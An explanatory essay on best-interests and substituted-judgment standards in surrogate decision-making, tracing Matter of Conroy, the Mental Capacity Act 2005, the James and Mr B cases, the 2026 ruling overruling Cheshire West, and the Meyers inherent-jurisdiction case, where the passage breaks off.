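# Best interests and autonomy when someone acts for a vulnerable person

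## Who decides when a person cannot, and by what standard

Surrogate decision-making means making choices for an adult who can no longer make them. Dementia, stroke and brain injury are common causes, and the choices range from changing tablets to selling a home or removing a feeding tube. A surrogate is any human who decides for the person, whether a relative, a doctor, a judge, someone the person appointed in advance, or a guardian appointed by a court to make personal decisions. Surrogates may try to choose what is best for the person, all things considered (the best-interests standard), or what the person would have chosen if able (substituted judgment). A newer standard in United Nations disability law replaces best interests with the person's will and preferences. Designers of software that acts for older people now face the same choice of standard.

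The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Matter of Conroy* (1985) shows how the older standards fit together. Claire Conroy had lived in one house since childhood, worked for a cosmetics company until she was 62 or 63, and never married. In 1979, when she was periodically confused but could still walk and talk, a court declared her incompetent and made her nephew, Thomas Whittemore, her guardian. He moved her to a nursing home. By early 1983 she was 84 and had severe dementia. She could not speak or leave her bed, gangrene had reached her left knee, and she received food and medicine through a tube from her nose to her stomach. She could still move her hands a little, and her eyes sometimes followed people. She sometimes moaned when nurses moved or fed her, and sometimes smiled when someone combed her hair.

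Whittemore asked a court for permission to remove the tube from his aunt. Two doctors testified that she would die of dehydration about a week after its removal. Her own doctor wanted the tube left in, while the guardian's expert would have taken it out with the family's consent. Whittemore relied on what he knew of his aunt. She feared doctors and, as far as he knew, had never seen one before 1979. When his wife took her to an emergency room, she refused to sign herself in. He said that all she and her sisters had wanted was to have their bills paid and to die in their own house.

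On 2 February 1983, the trial judge in *In Re Conroy* (New Jersey Superior Court, 1983) gave permission to remove Conroy's tube, on the ground that her life had become "impossibly and permanently burdensome". She died on 15 February with the tube still in place and an appeal pending, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The appeal court then reversed the judge's decision and called removal tantamount to killing her. The state's Supreme Court took the case even though Conroy was dead, because the question would recur and the people it concerned would often die before a court could answer it.

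### The three tests in Conroy

The court began with the right of a capable adult to refuse treatment, which ordinarily covers any treatment, even at the risk of death. It held that she keeps this right after she loses the ability to use it, but it is then hard to know whether someone else is using it as she would. The court set out three tests and let a guardian stop life-sustaining treatment if the evidence met any one of them.

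Under the subjective test, which comes first, a guardian may stop treatment when it is clear that this particular person would have refused it in these circumstances, whatever a reasonable or average person would choose. The evidence may be a living will, a spoken instruction to a relative or doctor, the choice of someone to decide for them, a reaction to another person's treatment, religious belief, or a consistent pattern of past decisions about medical care. The court would give little weight to an offhand remark made twenty years earlier, when the person was young and healthy, but a considered position held for years, especially in writing, could be clear proof. The guardian also needs at least as much medical information as a capable person would expect before deciding.

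In 1976 the judges had allowed the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, to authorise the removal of her respirator, but had disregarded what she once told friends about artificially prolonging the lives of the terminally ill. They now held that this had been a mistake and that such remarks should be considered.

Under the limited-objective test, the guardian needs less proof of the person's wishes than under the subjective test but must also prove facts about her condition. There must be "some trustworthy evidence" that she would have refused the treatment, and remarks too vague or casual for the subjective test may be enough. The burdens of living with the treatment must also markedly outweigh the benefits. The court counted as burdens the pain and suffering of life with the treatment, minus the pain she would probably feel if it stopped, and as benefits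 any physical pleasure, emotional enjoyment or intellectual satisfaction she could still have. The subtraction mattered for Conroy because both doctors thought that dying of dehydration could be painful.

The pure-objective test applies when a person left no trustworthy sign of what she would have wanted. It requires the same weighing of burdens against benefits, and her pain with the treatment must also be recurring, unavoidable and so severe that continuing treatment would be inhumane. Even then, a guardian may not stop treatment if the patient once said that she wanted to live whatever the pain.

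The less a guardian knows about the person's wishes, the more suffering he has to prove. If he has clear proof that she would have refused treatment, he does not have to show that she is in pain.

The evidence about Conroy met none of the tests. Her avoidance of doctors was enough to meet the limited-objective test's lower standard for showing intent, but it was not clear proof of her wishes. She had let her nephew's wife, a nurse, look after her through several illnesses, and nobody had found out how she responded to the deaths of her three sisters or what her own moral and religious beliefs were. The evidence of pain was even weaker. Her moans might have been reflexes, she may have pulled at the tube without meaning to, and the trial judge had turned down a neurologist who might have explained her reactions. Nobody had looked into other ways of feeding her. The court said that a surrogate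 should err on the side of preserving life when the evidence is equivocal.

Justice Handler, who dissented in part, thought that tests based on pain would in most cases rule out a natural death. He cited a hospice that reported completely controlling pain in over 99 per cent of its dying patients, and a finding that fewer than half of people with cancer have substantial problems with pain. He pointed out that under these tests Conroy would have died just as she did, with the tube still in her body. Because some people dread dependence at least as much as pain, he wanted surrogates to weigh that dread, along with privacy, dignity and bodily integrity. The majority answered that wider powers to judge other people's lives would create an "intolerable risk" for isolated and defenceless people.

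Handler seems right that the pain tests would seldom be met, but his own standard may not have helped Conroy. He would have required a coma or profound unconsciousness. He described her as unconscious, but both doctors had testified that she was not comatose, and one called her awake.

The New Jersey Supreme Court confined its tests to people like her: elderly nursing-home residents who had once been capable of deciding for themselves, had severe and permanent impairments, and had about a year or less to live. Two years later, in 1987, it wrote guidelines for residents in a persistent vegetative state, and in *Matter of Jobes* it considered the case of one who was not elderly.

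### The usual order of standards

Writers on the subject usually use a simpler sequence. A surrogate follows the person's express instruction if she left one that fits the situation. If she did not, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, working out from her values and past choices what she would have decided. A surrogate who knows too little for that decides by the person's best interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* presents this ordering as the orthodox one. A task force report, *When Others Must Choose*, has the same core. According to the Catholic Health Association's *Book Review*, it calls for surrogates to follow the person's own preferences where they know them and her best interests where they do not.

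Conroy's tests only roughly match the sequence. The subjective test covers both written instructions and inferences from past conduct, as long as they make clear what the person would have wanted. The limited-objective test combines weak evidence of the person's wishes with a judgment about their welfare. Only the pure-objective test is entirely a best-interests test, and a past wish to live still overrides it.

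The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the order its best-known defence, first for elderly people in *Deciding for Others* (1986) and then as a general theory in their book of the same name (1989). They rest the order on two values, the person's self-determination and her well-being. An express instruction comes first because the person made the decision herself while she still could, and a surrogate who carries it out adds the least of his own judgment. Substituted judgment also serves self-determination, but less directly, because the surrogate has to reconstruct a decision that the person never made, and his own fears and preferences can influence the result. When there is no instruction and too little evidence to reconstruct a decision, the surrogate can still serve the person's well-being by following the best interests standard.

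The judges in Conroy's case reasoned that a person's choices still matter when she can no longer notice whether anyone respects them, so her well-being need not come first. They compared this to a will, which the law carries out although the testator never sees the gift arrive. They also gave the best reason for limiting substituted judgment. A surrogate can respect someone's self-determination only if he knows what she would have wanted, and without adequate proof of that, they wrote, it is "naive to pretend" that self-determination is the basis of the decision. A surrogate who guesses at her wishes is really judging her welfare, and should do so openly.

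The earlier standards in the order cannot be applied to people who have never had capacity, such as adults with a profound intellectual disability from birth, because they have made no competent choices to work from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that best interests is the only option for them. Even when an instruction fits the situation, following it can seem wrong to everyone involved. *Case and Commentary* (2009), which applies Buchanan and Brock's hierarchy, describes a Mr. Abbot, whose medical record contained a directive against resuscitation. His three children asked the doctor to ignore it because their father, though cognitively impaired, was enjoying his days in the nursing home. Under the hierarchy, the directive takes priority, but whether earlier wishes should always override present contentment is a hard question.

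The order also doesn't settle who the surrogate should be. Buchanan and Brock separated the principles for choosing a surrogate from the principles that guide the surrogate's choices. People usually don't notice the difference. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, observed that decisions go smoothly when everyone agrees on who should act and what the person would have wanted, and that the family's authority needs a justification only when they disagree.

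Most American states require guardians by statute to use substituted judgment or to act in the person's "best interest", but Dayton (2012) remarks in *Standards for Health Care Decision-Making* that the meaning of these phrases is never clear. Whitton and Frolik (2012) found in *Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians* that most American jurisdictions had no stated standard for decisions outside health care, so a guardian deciding where someone should live could have less legal guidance than one deciding about a feeding tube.

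### Capacity for a particular decision

A surrogate should not apply any of these standards while the person can decide for herself. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, so a finding about one decision does not carry over to the next. Conroy had been under guardianship since 1979, but the Supreme Court held that this did not show she lacked the capacity to decide about the tube. Before a guardian could make that decision for her, a court would have needed clear and convincing proof that she could not make it and would not regain the ability, including evidence from at least two doctors who had examined her.

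Lawyers and clinicians usually look for four abilities. The person must understand the relevant information, weigh the options and communicate a choice by some means. English law adds that she must retain the information at least long enough to decide, while American clinicians more often add appreciation, meaning that she grasps that the information applies to her. The New Jersey judges named three abilities, understanding, evaluating and communicating, and treated the lack of any one as enough for incapacity.

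A woman with moderate dementia may have capacity for some decisions and not others. At lunch she chooses soup over a sandwich. One of her two carers is patient and the other is always in a hurry, and she asks for the patient one to help her wash. She gives the same reason when asked again a week later. She has capacity for both choices. When her son raises the sale of her house, she says she would like to sell, and she can repeat the price. But an hour later she talks about going back to the house to sleep, and when her son asks where she would live after the sale, she names the same address. She does not appreciate that selling would mean leaving, so she cannot weigh the money against the home. A surrogate may have to decide about the house, but that does not give anyone the authority to choose her lunch or replace her carer.

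Whether a person can decide depends on the time as much as the subject. If she follows the conversation well in the mornings and badly after supper, her son should bring the papers in the morning, and he may find that she can decide about the house. Conroy too was sometimes lucid when she entered the nursing home. The four abilities concern how a person reaches a choice, so a capable woman may sell her house for less than it is worth because she likes the buyer. Stopping her for her own good is paternalism, which needs a separate defence.

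### What "interests" may mean

Best interests sounds like a single idea. The people who argued over Claire Conroy had at least three different ones in mind.

Interests can mean a person's welfare as someone else judges it. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Competence, Capacity, and Surrogate Decision-Making* comes close to this when it explains a best-interests decision as an attempt to say what most people would choose. The trial judge and Conroy's doctor both judged her life from outside and reached opposite conclusions. The judge found her life impossibly burdensome, while the doctor said that she was a human being and that he guessed she had a right to live.

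A second meaning of best interests is the person's welfare as judged by her own values. Dayton gives the example of a blood transfusion, which raises no religious question for most seriously ill people but violates a biblical command for most Jehovah's Witnesses. A surrogate who counts only the medical benefit ignores most of what is at stake for them. In Conroy's case, this meaning would give weight to her fear of doctors and her wish to die at home, whether or not she still remembered either. It is close to substituted judgment, but the two can differ because people often choose against their own good to help someone else, such as a sister or grandchild. Substituted judgment would have the surrogate make the sacrifice the person would have made, while a surrogate protecting the person's welfare, as that person's values define it, might decline to.

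Interests can also mean present experience, what her days are like now. This includes her moaning when the nurses fed her and her smile when someone combed her hair. The majority called their two objective tests "best interests" tests, but the central weighing in both covers little else. They acknowledged this by describing it as best interests "in a narrow sense". Handler's basic complaint was that they had chosen the narrowest meaning.

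The meaning given to "best interests" can decide a case. If the tube caused Conroy no pain, it did little or no harm to her present experience, but it may have gone against much of what she had valued, and a visitor might have seen it as ordinary good nursing. A guardian who says only that he is acting in her best interests has not said which meaning he is using.

### Duties to the person, and the difference between vulnerability and incapacity

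Surrogates have power over people who often cannot check how they use it, and the law attaches duties to that power. A fiduciary is legally bound to use power over another person's affairs loyally, carefully and for that person's benefit. A principal is the person an agent acts for, such as a woman who signs a durable power of attorney, a written grant of authority that continues after she loses capacity. Guardians are also fiduciaries, but a court appoints them. Dayton cites the legal scholar Lawrence Frolik's point that a guardian in effect serves both the person and the court, whose interests sometimes differ.

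Vulnerability is different from incapacity, though the two are easy to confuse. A person is vulnerable if illness, isolation or dependence on others makes them easy to harm or exploit, and lacks capacity if they cannot make the decision in question. A woman who relies on a single carer to get out of bed is vulnerable, but she may have capacity for every decision in her life. A healthy man with family to look after him still lacks capacity for the hour or two he is under anaesthetic.

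Many nursing-home residents are both vulnerable and unable to decide for themselves, and the judges in Conroy's case treated the two conditions differently. They used a Senate committee's work from the 1970s to describe how vulnerable residents were. The average age was 82, more than half had no living parent, sibling or child, and doctors' visits were rare and brief. Conroy's own doctor visited about once a month. This vulnerability did not reduce what a capable resident could decide. The judges said her right to refuse treatment would not depend on her medical condition or prognosis.

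For residents without capacity, they added checks on the surrogate. Anyone who planned to stop life-sustaining treatment had to notify the state's ombudsman for the institutionalised elderly, who had to investigate every such notice as possible abuse. Two doctors with no ties to the nursing home or the attending doctor had to confirm the diagnosis and prognosis. The guardian could then decide to stop treatment, but only if the attending doctor and the ombudsman agreed. If the guardian relied on either of the objective tests, which did not require clear proof of what the resident wanted, the resident's spouse, parents and children also had to agree, or the next of kin if there were none of these.

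## Two English patients and the weight of their wishes

The New Jersey judges wrote three tests, and the one a guardian had to meet depended on how much he knew about the person. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales, sets a single standard for everyone who acts for an adult without capacity, from a daughter paying a gas bill to a judge ruling on surgery. They must act in the adult's best interests. Parliament did not define the phrase but gave surrogates a list of things to consider, including what the person wants, and left them to decide how much each counts.

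Two hospital cases show how much depends on that. David James's family believed he wanted doctors to keep treating him, while his hospital wanted permission to withhold some treatments. A man known in court as Mr B refused an amputation, although he would die without it. Mr Justice Peter Jackson was the first judge to hear each case.

### Before anyone else may decide

Three of the five principles in section 1 of the Act apply before a surrogate may decide anything. One requires him to assume that the person has capacity unless someone establishes, on the balance of probabilities, that she lacks it. Her age or diagnosis is not enough to establish this. She must lack one of the four abilities that make up capacity because of an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. A woman who cannot decide only because a relative frightens her does not lack capacity under this definition, but English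 judges have developed a separate power to protect some vulnerable adults who have capacity.

Nobody may treat the person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her do so have failed. These steps include using simple language and pictures.

People also may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Coggon and Kong (2021), in *From Best Interests to Better Interests*, describe how ministers defended this principle in Parliament. Baroness Ashton, a junior minister, invited any member of the House of Lords who had never made an unwise decision to stand up. Lord Brennan proposed an amendment to let doctors and courts disregard "wholly irrational" decisions, but it failed. Lord Christopher objected that looking at one decision at a time would hide the combined effect of many unwise ones. His objection is serious in cases of dementia, because a person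 can lose her savings through many small payments, each of which she seems to understand.

If the person still cannot decide, the surrogate must act in her best interests. Before he acts, he must consider whether he could achieve the same purpose just as effectively in a way that restricts her rights and freedom less.

Suppose the woman with moderate dementia who could not weigh the sale of her house has a son with legal authority over her property. If she still can't weigh it when he explains it in plain words in the morning, he has to ask whether renting out the house would pay for her care as well as selling it would.

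### The best-interests checklist

Under section 4, a surrogate who is working out a person's best interests must:

- avoid relying merely on her age, appearance, condition or behaviour;
- ask whether she is likely to have capacity for this decision later, and when;
- encourage her to take part as fully as she can;
- have no wish to bring about her death, if the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment;
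- consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, along with the beliefs, values and other factors that would probably influence her if she could decide;
- consult, where practicable and appropriate, anyone she named, her carers, people interested in her welfare, anyone she appointed under a lasting power of attorney, and any deputy appointed by a court.

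A surrogate complies with the section if he takes these steps and then reasonably believes that he is acting in her best interests. A carer who washes or feeds her on that basis is in much the same legal position as if she had agreed. To restrain her, the carer must also reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is.

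The list does not settle which consideration should prevail when two conflict. The government's Explanatory Notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state that best interests is an objective test, not substituted judgment, and that no factor has priority over another. They add that a carefully considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight.

This was a deliberate compromise, and *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* (Series, 2016) explains its origins. Before the Act, in a case about sterilising a woman with learning disabilities, the House of Lords held that doctors could treat an adult who could not consent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support them. Series was struck by how little the judges had written about the woman's own view. The Law Commission, the official law-reform body whose proposals became section 4, wanted surrogates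 to try to see the decision from the person's point of view.

The Commission still rejected pure substituted judgment. Someone who once said she liked something has not made a decision in advance, her past and present wishes may conflict, and some people have never had capacity. Others have been notoriously bad judges of certain matters, and the Commission thought that a surrogate would inevitably censor some of the choices he was supposed to reconstruct.

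### David James

David James was about 68 when he went into hospital in May 2012. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court weighs in on patient's best interests* (2013), he had a problem with a stoma, a surgical opening in the abdomen, dating from successful treatment for colon cancer in 2001. The official summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013) gives the rest of his history. He caught an infection, his lungs and kidneys were damaged, and his blood pressure stayed low. Doctors put him on a ventilator in the critical care unit. Over the following months he had a stroke and one infection after another, and his condition fluctuated. After July his doctors considered that he lacked capacity to decide about his treatment. He still seemed to recognise his wife, family and friends, and to enjoy their visits.

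In September the hospital trust went to the Court of Protection, which hears cases under the Act. It asked for a declaration that, if he got worse, withholding certain treatments would be in his best interests. Mental Health Law Online's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v David James* (2013) lists the treatments as cardiopulmonary resuscitation, invasive support for his circulation, and treatment to replace his kidney function. All were painful or physically drastic. His family accepted that he would never regain his old quality of life, but they thought he enjoyed the life he had and would want it to continue.

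The argument depended on two words in the Code of Practice, the official guidance for people who apply the Act. Under the Code, withholding life-sustaining treatment may be in a person's best interests when the treatment is "futile" or overly burdensome, or when there is no prospect of "recovery".

Peter Jackson refused the declarations on 6 December 2012. He held that these words did not cover a treatment that could return Mr James to a quality of life he would regard as worthwhile, even if not to full health.

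The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 December, after Mr James had deteriorated further. The judges measured futility by whether a treatment would improve his general health, and defined recovery as becoming well enough to avert the looming prospect of death. They also thought his wishes should be judged by what a reasonable patient would think. On their reading, a treatment that gave Mr James another month of visits from his wife would be futile if it left him as ill as before. He died on 31 December after a cardiac arrest.

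The Supreme Court heard his widow's appeal anyway, because the question was important and the lower courts had approached it so differently. Lady Hale preferred the trial judge's reading of "futile" and "recovery", and the other four judges agreed with her. On that reading, a treatment is futile if it is ineffective or of no benefit to the patient, and it can benefit him without affecting the underlying disease. Recovery means resuming a quality of life that he would regard as worthwhile, whatever his doctors think of it.

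She also rejected the standard of what a reasonable patient would think. In a passage reproduced in 39 Essex Chambers' *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust (Respondent) v James (Appellant)*, she wrote that the purpose of the best interests test is to consider matters from the person's point of view. His wishes, feelings and values matter because they help a surrogate find "the choice which is right for him as an individual human being".

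Lady Hale also confirmed that courts should ask whether doctors may lawfully give a treatment, and need not find a reason that allows them to withhold it. Invasive treatment normally needs consent, and when a person cannot consent, it is lawful only if it is in his best interests. Courts strongly presume that staying alive is in a person's best interests, but they still have to weigh the burdens of treatment against what continued life would offer him.

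The Supreme Court nevertheless dismissed his widow's appeal, because the Court of Appeal had reached the right result, though by the wrong reasoning. Peter Jackson had been entitled to his conclusion on the evidence before him on 6 December, when Mr James's condition was still fluctuating. The Court of Appeal had newer evidence. By then there was only a very slim chance that Mr James would regain even the limited life he had been enjoying, so the treatments offered him too little to justify putting him through them. His wishes would probably not have changed the result. His side's counsel could claim at most that he would probably have wanted treatment until it became hopeless, and by 21 December it was nearly hopeless.

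### Mr B

Series describes the second case, *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), in full. Mr B was 73 and had lived alone in a squalid upstairs flat. He spent his days browsing charity shops and collecting books, paintings, clocks and radios. His care co-ordinator called him "fiercely independent". His partner of twenty years had died in 2000, and nobody visited him in hospital. Doctors had diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia when he was a young man. For several years he had heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary. He told the judge that the voices stopped him from thieving.

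He went into hospital in July 2014 with a chronic foot ulcer. In January 2015, after his psychosis returned, he moved to a psychiatric hospital, where he was later detained. He resisted treatment for his diabetes and his foot. By August 2015 his mental health had begun to improve, but the infection in his foot had reached the bone and spread through his body.

The doctors told the court that without an amputation above the knee, infection would overwhelm him within days and kill him. With the operation, antibiotics and better control of his diabetes, he could learn to use an artificial limb. But he would not be able to go home. At best he would move to a care home or, more probably, a nursing home, and his partner had died in one.

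Peter Jackson found that Mr B lacked capacity to refuse the operation. Mr B thought that the Lord did not want him to lose the leg and that it would get better without surgery. He became agitated and cut conversations short before anyone could take him through the options.

The finding is open to some doubt, because Mr B also told the judge that he knew his condition was serious and did not want the operation even if he was going to die. He seems to have understood at least part of what was at stake. If the judge had found that he had capacity, the case would have ended there, because a capable adult may refuse treatment for any reason or none.

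The hospital trust's lawyers argued that the views of someone without capacity count for less in principle than those of someone who has it. Peter Jackson replied that incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights and freedoms. He would not automatically give the person's views less weight. They may deserve great weight in one case and very little in another, with no theoretical limit either way. A man with capacity could quite reasonably have refused this operation, and the judge did not think Mr B should lose that option because of his disability.

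The lawyers also wanted the judge to give little weight to Mr B's religious beliefs, because they were so closely connected with the illness that had taken away his capacity. This argument was more difficult, because if a man refused surgery over a week-old belief that the surgeon was a poisoner, few people would think that respecting him required leaving him to die. The judge thought Mr B's beliefs were different because they were part of who he was, and that imagining him without his illnesses and beliefs was as pointless as imagining "an unmusical Mozart". Mr B had lived with the voices for years, and his illness had not usually caused him much distress.

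Series reads the judgment as based more on Mr B's independence than on his faith. The operation would have taken away his remaining independence and given him a future he did not want, after a struggle he would have had to endure alone. The judge held that amputating against his will was not in his best interests. Surgeons could operate only if he changed his mind, which was unlikely, and otherwise he would receive palliative care.

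Peter Jackson had read reports of Mr B's views but did not feel able to decide without meeting him. After the meeting he understood Mr B's personality better, and Mr B seemed glad to have put his case. Later that year, another judge followed his example and visited a person whom the court papers portrayed as a violent sociopath, but found someone "a world away" from that description.

### The same checklist, applied twice

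Both cases left doctors free to withhold a treatment that might have prolonged a man's life. Mr James probably wanted treatment, but by the end it could do little for him. Mr B did not want an operation that would probably have worked. His case is therefore better evidence of how much weight a person's wishes can carry, because the medical evidence and the presumption in favour of life both supported operating.

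Section 4 requires a surrogate to consult other people and to involve the person himself. Mr James could no longer explain what he valued, but his family could, and his pleasure in their visits supported what they said. Mr B had no family to speak for him, but he could speak for himself, so the judge's visit partly replaced consulting relatives. Section 4 also requires the surrogate to consider whether capacity might return. Mr B's mental health was improving, but his infection was too urgent for the decision to wait.

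The two men's values mattered more than any of this. For Mr James, life in a hospital bed was worth living as long as his family visited. Mr B did not want to live in a nursing home, even with a working artificial leg. If Mr B had asked for the operation, it is hard to imagine a judge stopping it. If Mr James had dreaded machines as Claire Conroy seems to have dreaded doctors, Peter Jackson would have found it hard to refuse the declarations on 6 December.

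Mr B's wish had one legal advantage over Mr James's because it was a refusal. A person with capacity can refuse a treatment but cannot make a doctor provide one, and a court deciding for someone without capacity has no more power than that person would have had. Even if Mr James had signed a statement demanding every treatment until he died, his doctors would not have had to comply.

### Substituted judgment under another name?

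Judges who decide from the person's own point of view seem to be using substituted judgment, whatever they call it. Coggon (2016), in *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests*, argues that best interests and substituted judgment need not diverge. He says the law protects a capable person's refusal because people have different values and are entitled to live by them, and that this reason still applies after someone loses capacity. If others can establish which values the person held on reflection, they should give those values the same weight as before. One of his examples is Mrs Ahsan, a Muslim woman in a vegetative state whose family wanted her care to follow Islamic values, although she would never be aware of it.

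Lady Hale wrote that the person's wishes need not prevail, but she said the same of a fully capable person's wishes, so her remark counts less against Coggon than it first appears to. Coggon makes a similar observation about Mr Burke, who had capacity and wanted a say in his future treatment. His values alone could not settle the matter because he was asking doctors to provide treatment, not to refrain from it.

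A 2015 decision about Mrs N, who was in a minimally conscious state, also supports Coggon. Mr Justice Hayden decided against continuing her treatment because he believed she would have regarded her condition as "grotesque". His reasoning is close to the New Jersey court's subjective test, under which a guardian with clear proof of the person's wishes did not have to show that the person was in pain.

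Substantial older case law supports the other side. In *Re P* (2009) and *Re M* (2011), both of which Coggon criticises, the judges held that the values of a person without capacity cannot settle the matter as a capable person's do, because best interests would then become substituted judgment. In 2008 another judge had suggested a presumption in favour of the person's wishes unless they were irrational, impracticable or irresponsible, or would do her too much harm, but later judges rejected this presumption. Series points out that the Supreme Court did not revive it in Mr James's case, where Lady Hale called his wishes "a component" of the decision.

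Judges have also continued to override people's wishes. Series describes a man with autism and mild learning disabilities whom a court removed from his mother's care against his will so that he could live more independently. In another case, a judge authorised the forcible sterilisation of a woman known as DD, and forced entry into her home, because another pregnancy would have put her health at serious risk. Many of the people whose wishes judges overrode had learning disabilities. Series wonders whether judges find such wishes less authentic because these people did not form them while they had capacity.

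Coggon and Kong trace part of the trouble to section 1. The law protects a capable woman's unwise decisions. Once she loses capacity, her surrogate must do what is best for her, and judges tend to take this to rule out an unwise choice, even one she would certainly have made. A woman who gave away money all her life might have to stop when she can no longer defend the habit.

Series describes how judges apply the law more accurately than Coggon does, though Coggon may be right about how they ought to apply it. A judge who disagrees with the person's wishes can still override them without meeting any fixed standard of justification.

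Mr B's case does not fit substituted judgment well either. A surrogate using that standard would have asked what Mr B would choose if he were able to decide and so understood that his leg would not heal. Peter Jackson refused to imagine a healthier man and gave weight to what Mr B actually wanted. Mr B's love of independence suggests that both approaches would have led to the same answer, but they might lead to different answers for someone whose illness had changed what she wanted.

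In 2015 the Law Commission provisionally proposed that surrogates should start by assuming that the person's past and present wishes determine her best interests. It was responding partly to a United Nations committee, which had concluded that best interests should give way to the person's will and preferences. Section 4 still contained no such assumption in April 2026.

### Practice outside the courtroom

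Relatives, carers, nurses and social workers make best-interests decisions too. In 2014, the year after Lady Hale's judgment, a House of Lords committee reviewed how the Act was working. Coggon and Kong quote its findings that people often did not make these decisions as Parliament had laid down and did not routinely give priority to the person's wishes, thoughts and feelings. The committee blamed "prevailing cultures of risk-aversion and paternalism" for obstructing unwise decisions.

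These criticisms are serious, but on priority the committee was asking for more than the Act plainly requires. The government itself says that no factor in section 4 has priority. A cautious care manager who considered a resident's wish to go out alone and then kept her indoors may have followed the checklist correctly.

Lawyers also told the committee that some judges were much more willing than others to meet the person, and judges agreed that such meetings were rare. Since 2015, court rules have required the Court of Protection to consider in every case how the person should take part, including whether she should have the chance to address the judge.

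### Contentment as consent

The wishes of people without capacity gained a new kind of legal force in 2026, in a dispute over confinement. When carers deprive someone of her liberty, Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles her to a proper legal procedure and a speedy decision by a court. In English care homes and hospitals, rules called the deprivation of liberty safeguards provide this. According to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*, they involve two independent assessors, a representative for the person and a route to the Court of Protection.

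In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court held that people without capacity to decide on their living arrangements were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they were happy.

Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) illustrates the effect with an 84-year-old woman who has advanced dementia and lives behind a keypad door. She calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave, but she counted as deprived of her liberty. So did many others, and applications in England rose from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 the following year. By 2022–23 councils were receiving about 300,000 a year and had a backlog of more than 120,000.

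In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), decided on 2 June, the UK Supreme Court overruled its earlier decision. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue guidance under which people without capacity could validly consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. All seven judges held that he could. They replaced the 2014 test with an assessment of the person's whole situation, including the kind of place, how normal life there is, the purpose of the restrictions and how the person responds to them. If someone has a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can show whether they are happy with them, their acceptance can count as valid consent. Where there is serious doubt about what the person feels, nobody should infer consent.

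The ruling takes a person's present feelings seriously, but if her contentment means that she is not deprived of her liberty, she loses the assessors, the representative and the route to court that came with the safeguards. The assessors and representative were also the people most likely to notice if she was calm only because of her medication. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the judges acknowledged that carers could misuse sedatives, physical restraints and monitoring, even in the person's own home. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reported that three charities that had intervened in the case called the decision "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

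Valid consent in this sense covers only confinement. The Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, told providers in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) that such consent is not consent to care or treatment, and that they must still act in a person's best interests whether or not she is deprived of her liberty. The woman behind the keypad door may be consenting to her confinement under Article 5, but someone else still has to decide under section 4 whether this is the right home for her.

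By November 2026, lower courts had been working out the details in a growing number of judgments, most of them tied to their own facts and not binding on other courts, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026). One judge has begun to set out how Article 8 of the Convention, the right to private and family life, protects people who are not deprived of their liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes his ruling on twin sisters in that position.

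Parliament passed a replacement for the safeguards in 2019, but most of it was still not in force in April 2026. The government consulted on the replacement and a new Code of Practice in 2022, then postponed the scheme in April 2023, according to Newham Council's *Mental capacity and deprivation of liberty safeguards*. Local Government Lawyer's *Consultation on Liberty Protection Safeguards to be launched by Government next year* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the government promised another consultation for the first half of 2026. After the June ruling, Chambers' *Supreme Court judgment on deprivation of liberty* described the timetable for amending the Code as unclear. The existing Code dates from 2007, six years before Lady Hale explained what "futile" and "recovery" mean in it.

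## Protecting an adult who can still decide

The Mental Capacity Act does not let anyone choose for an adult who can make the decision, however unwise the choice. The High Court has a separate power, which judges developed case by case. In 2019 Mr Justice Hayden used it to stop a 97-year-old man from living with his son, although he accepted that the man had capacity to decide where he lived and with whom. The usual objections to paternalism apply more directly to this order than to the decisions about Mr James and Mr B, who had both lost capacity.

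### Douglas Meyers and his son

Douglas Meyers was a decorated Royal Navy veteran, blind, diabetic and a little hard of hearing. According to Hayden's judgment in *Southend-on-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (2019), he followed the news on the radio, had views on Brexit and hoped to reach 100 and receive a telegram from the Queen. He had lived in the same bungalow for forty years and shared it with a son, KF, who used illegal drugs. Mr Meyers had promised his dying wife that he would look after KF.

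Southend council first went to court in March 2017 because KF was damaging the bungalow and frightening carers away. One care agency agreed to come back if the council bought personal safety devices for its staff, but withdrew after about two weeks. Mr Meyers sometimes sent carers away himself. In June 2018 a judge declared that the council had met its legal duties to him.

On 27 September 2018 Mr Meyers rang an emergency care line fifteen times. Social workers found him half naked in a room with no heating and no glass in the patio doors. He had been sleeping on wooden slats, and there was blood and faeces on the floor. He said he had gone two days without food or drink. Dehydration and a urinary infection had made him hallucinate, and he almost certainly lacked capacity at that point. A social worker spent five hours persuading him to go to a care home.

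Mr Meyers recovered there. In October he told the court he did not want KF to keep living with him, and he gave KF notice to leave, but KF stayed. By 6 November Mr Meyers had changed his mind and wanted to go home and live with KF. He still wanted this even after the council told him it could not arrange carers or repairs while KF was in the house.

In December Hayden made a temporary order that Mr Meyers stay in the care home. The council had supported his wish to go home and had asked only for another declaration that it had done its duty. The council tried to appeal, with the support of Mr Meyers's own lawyers, but failed.

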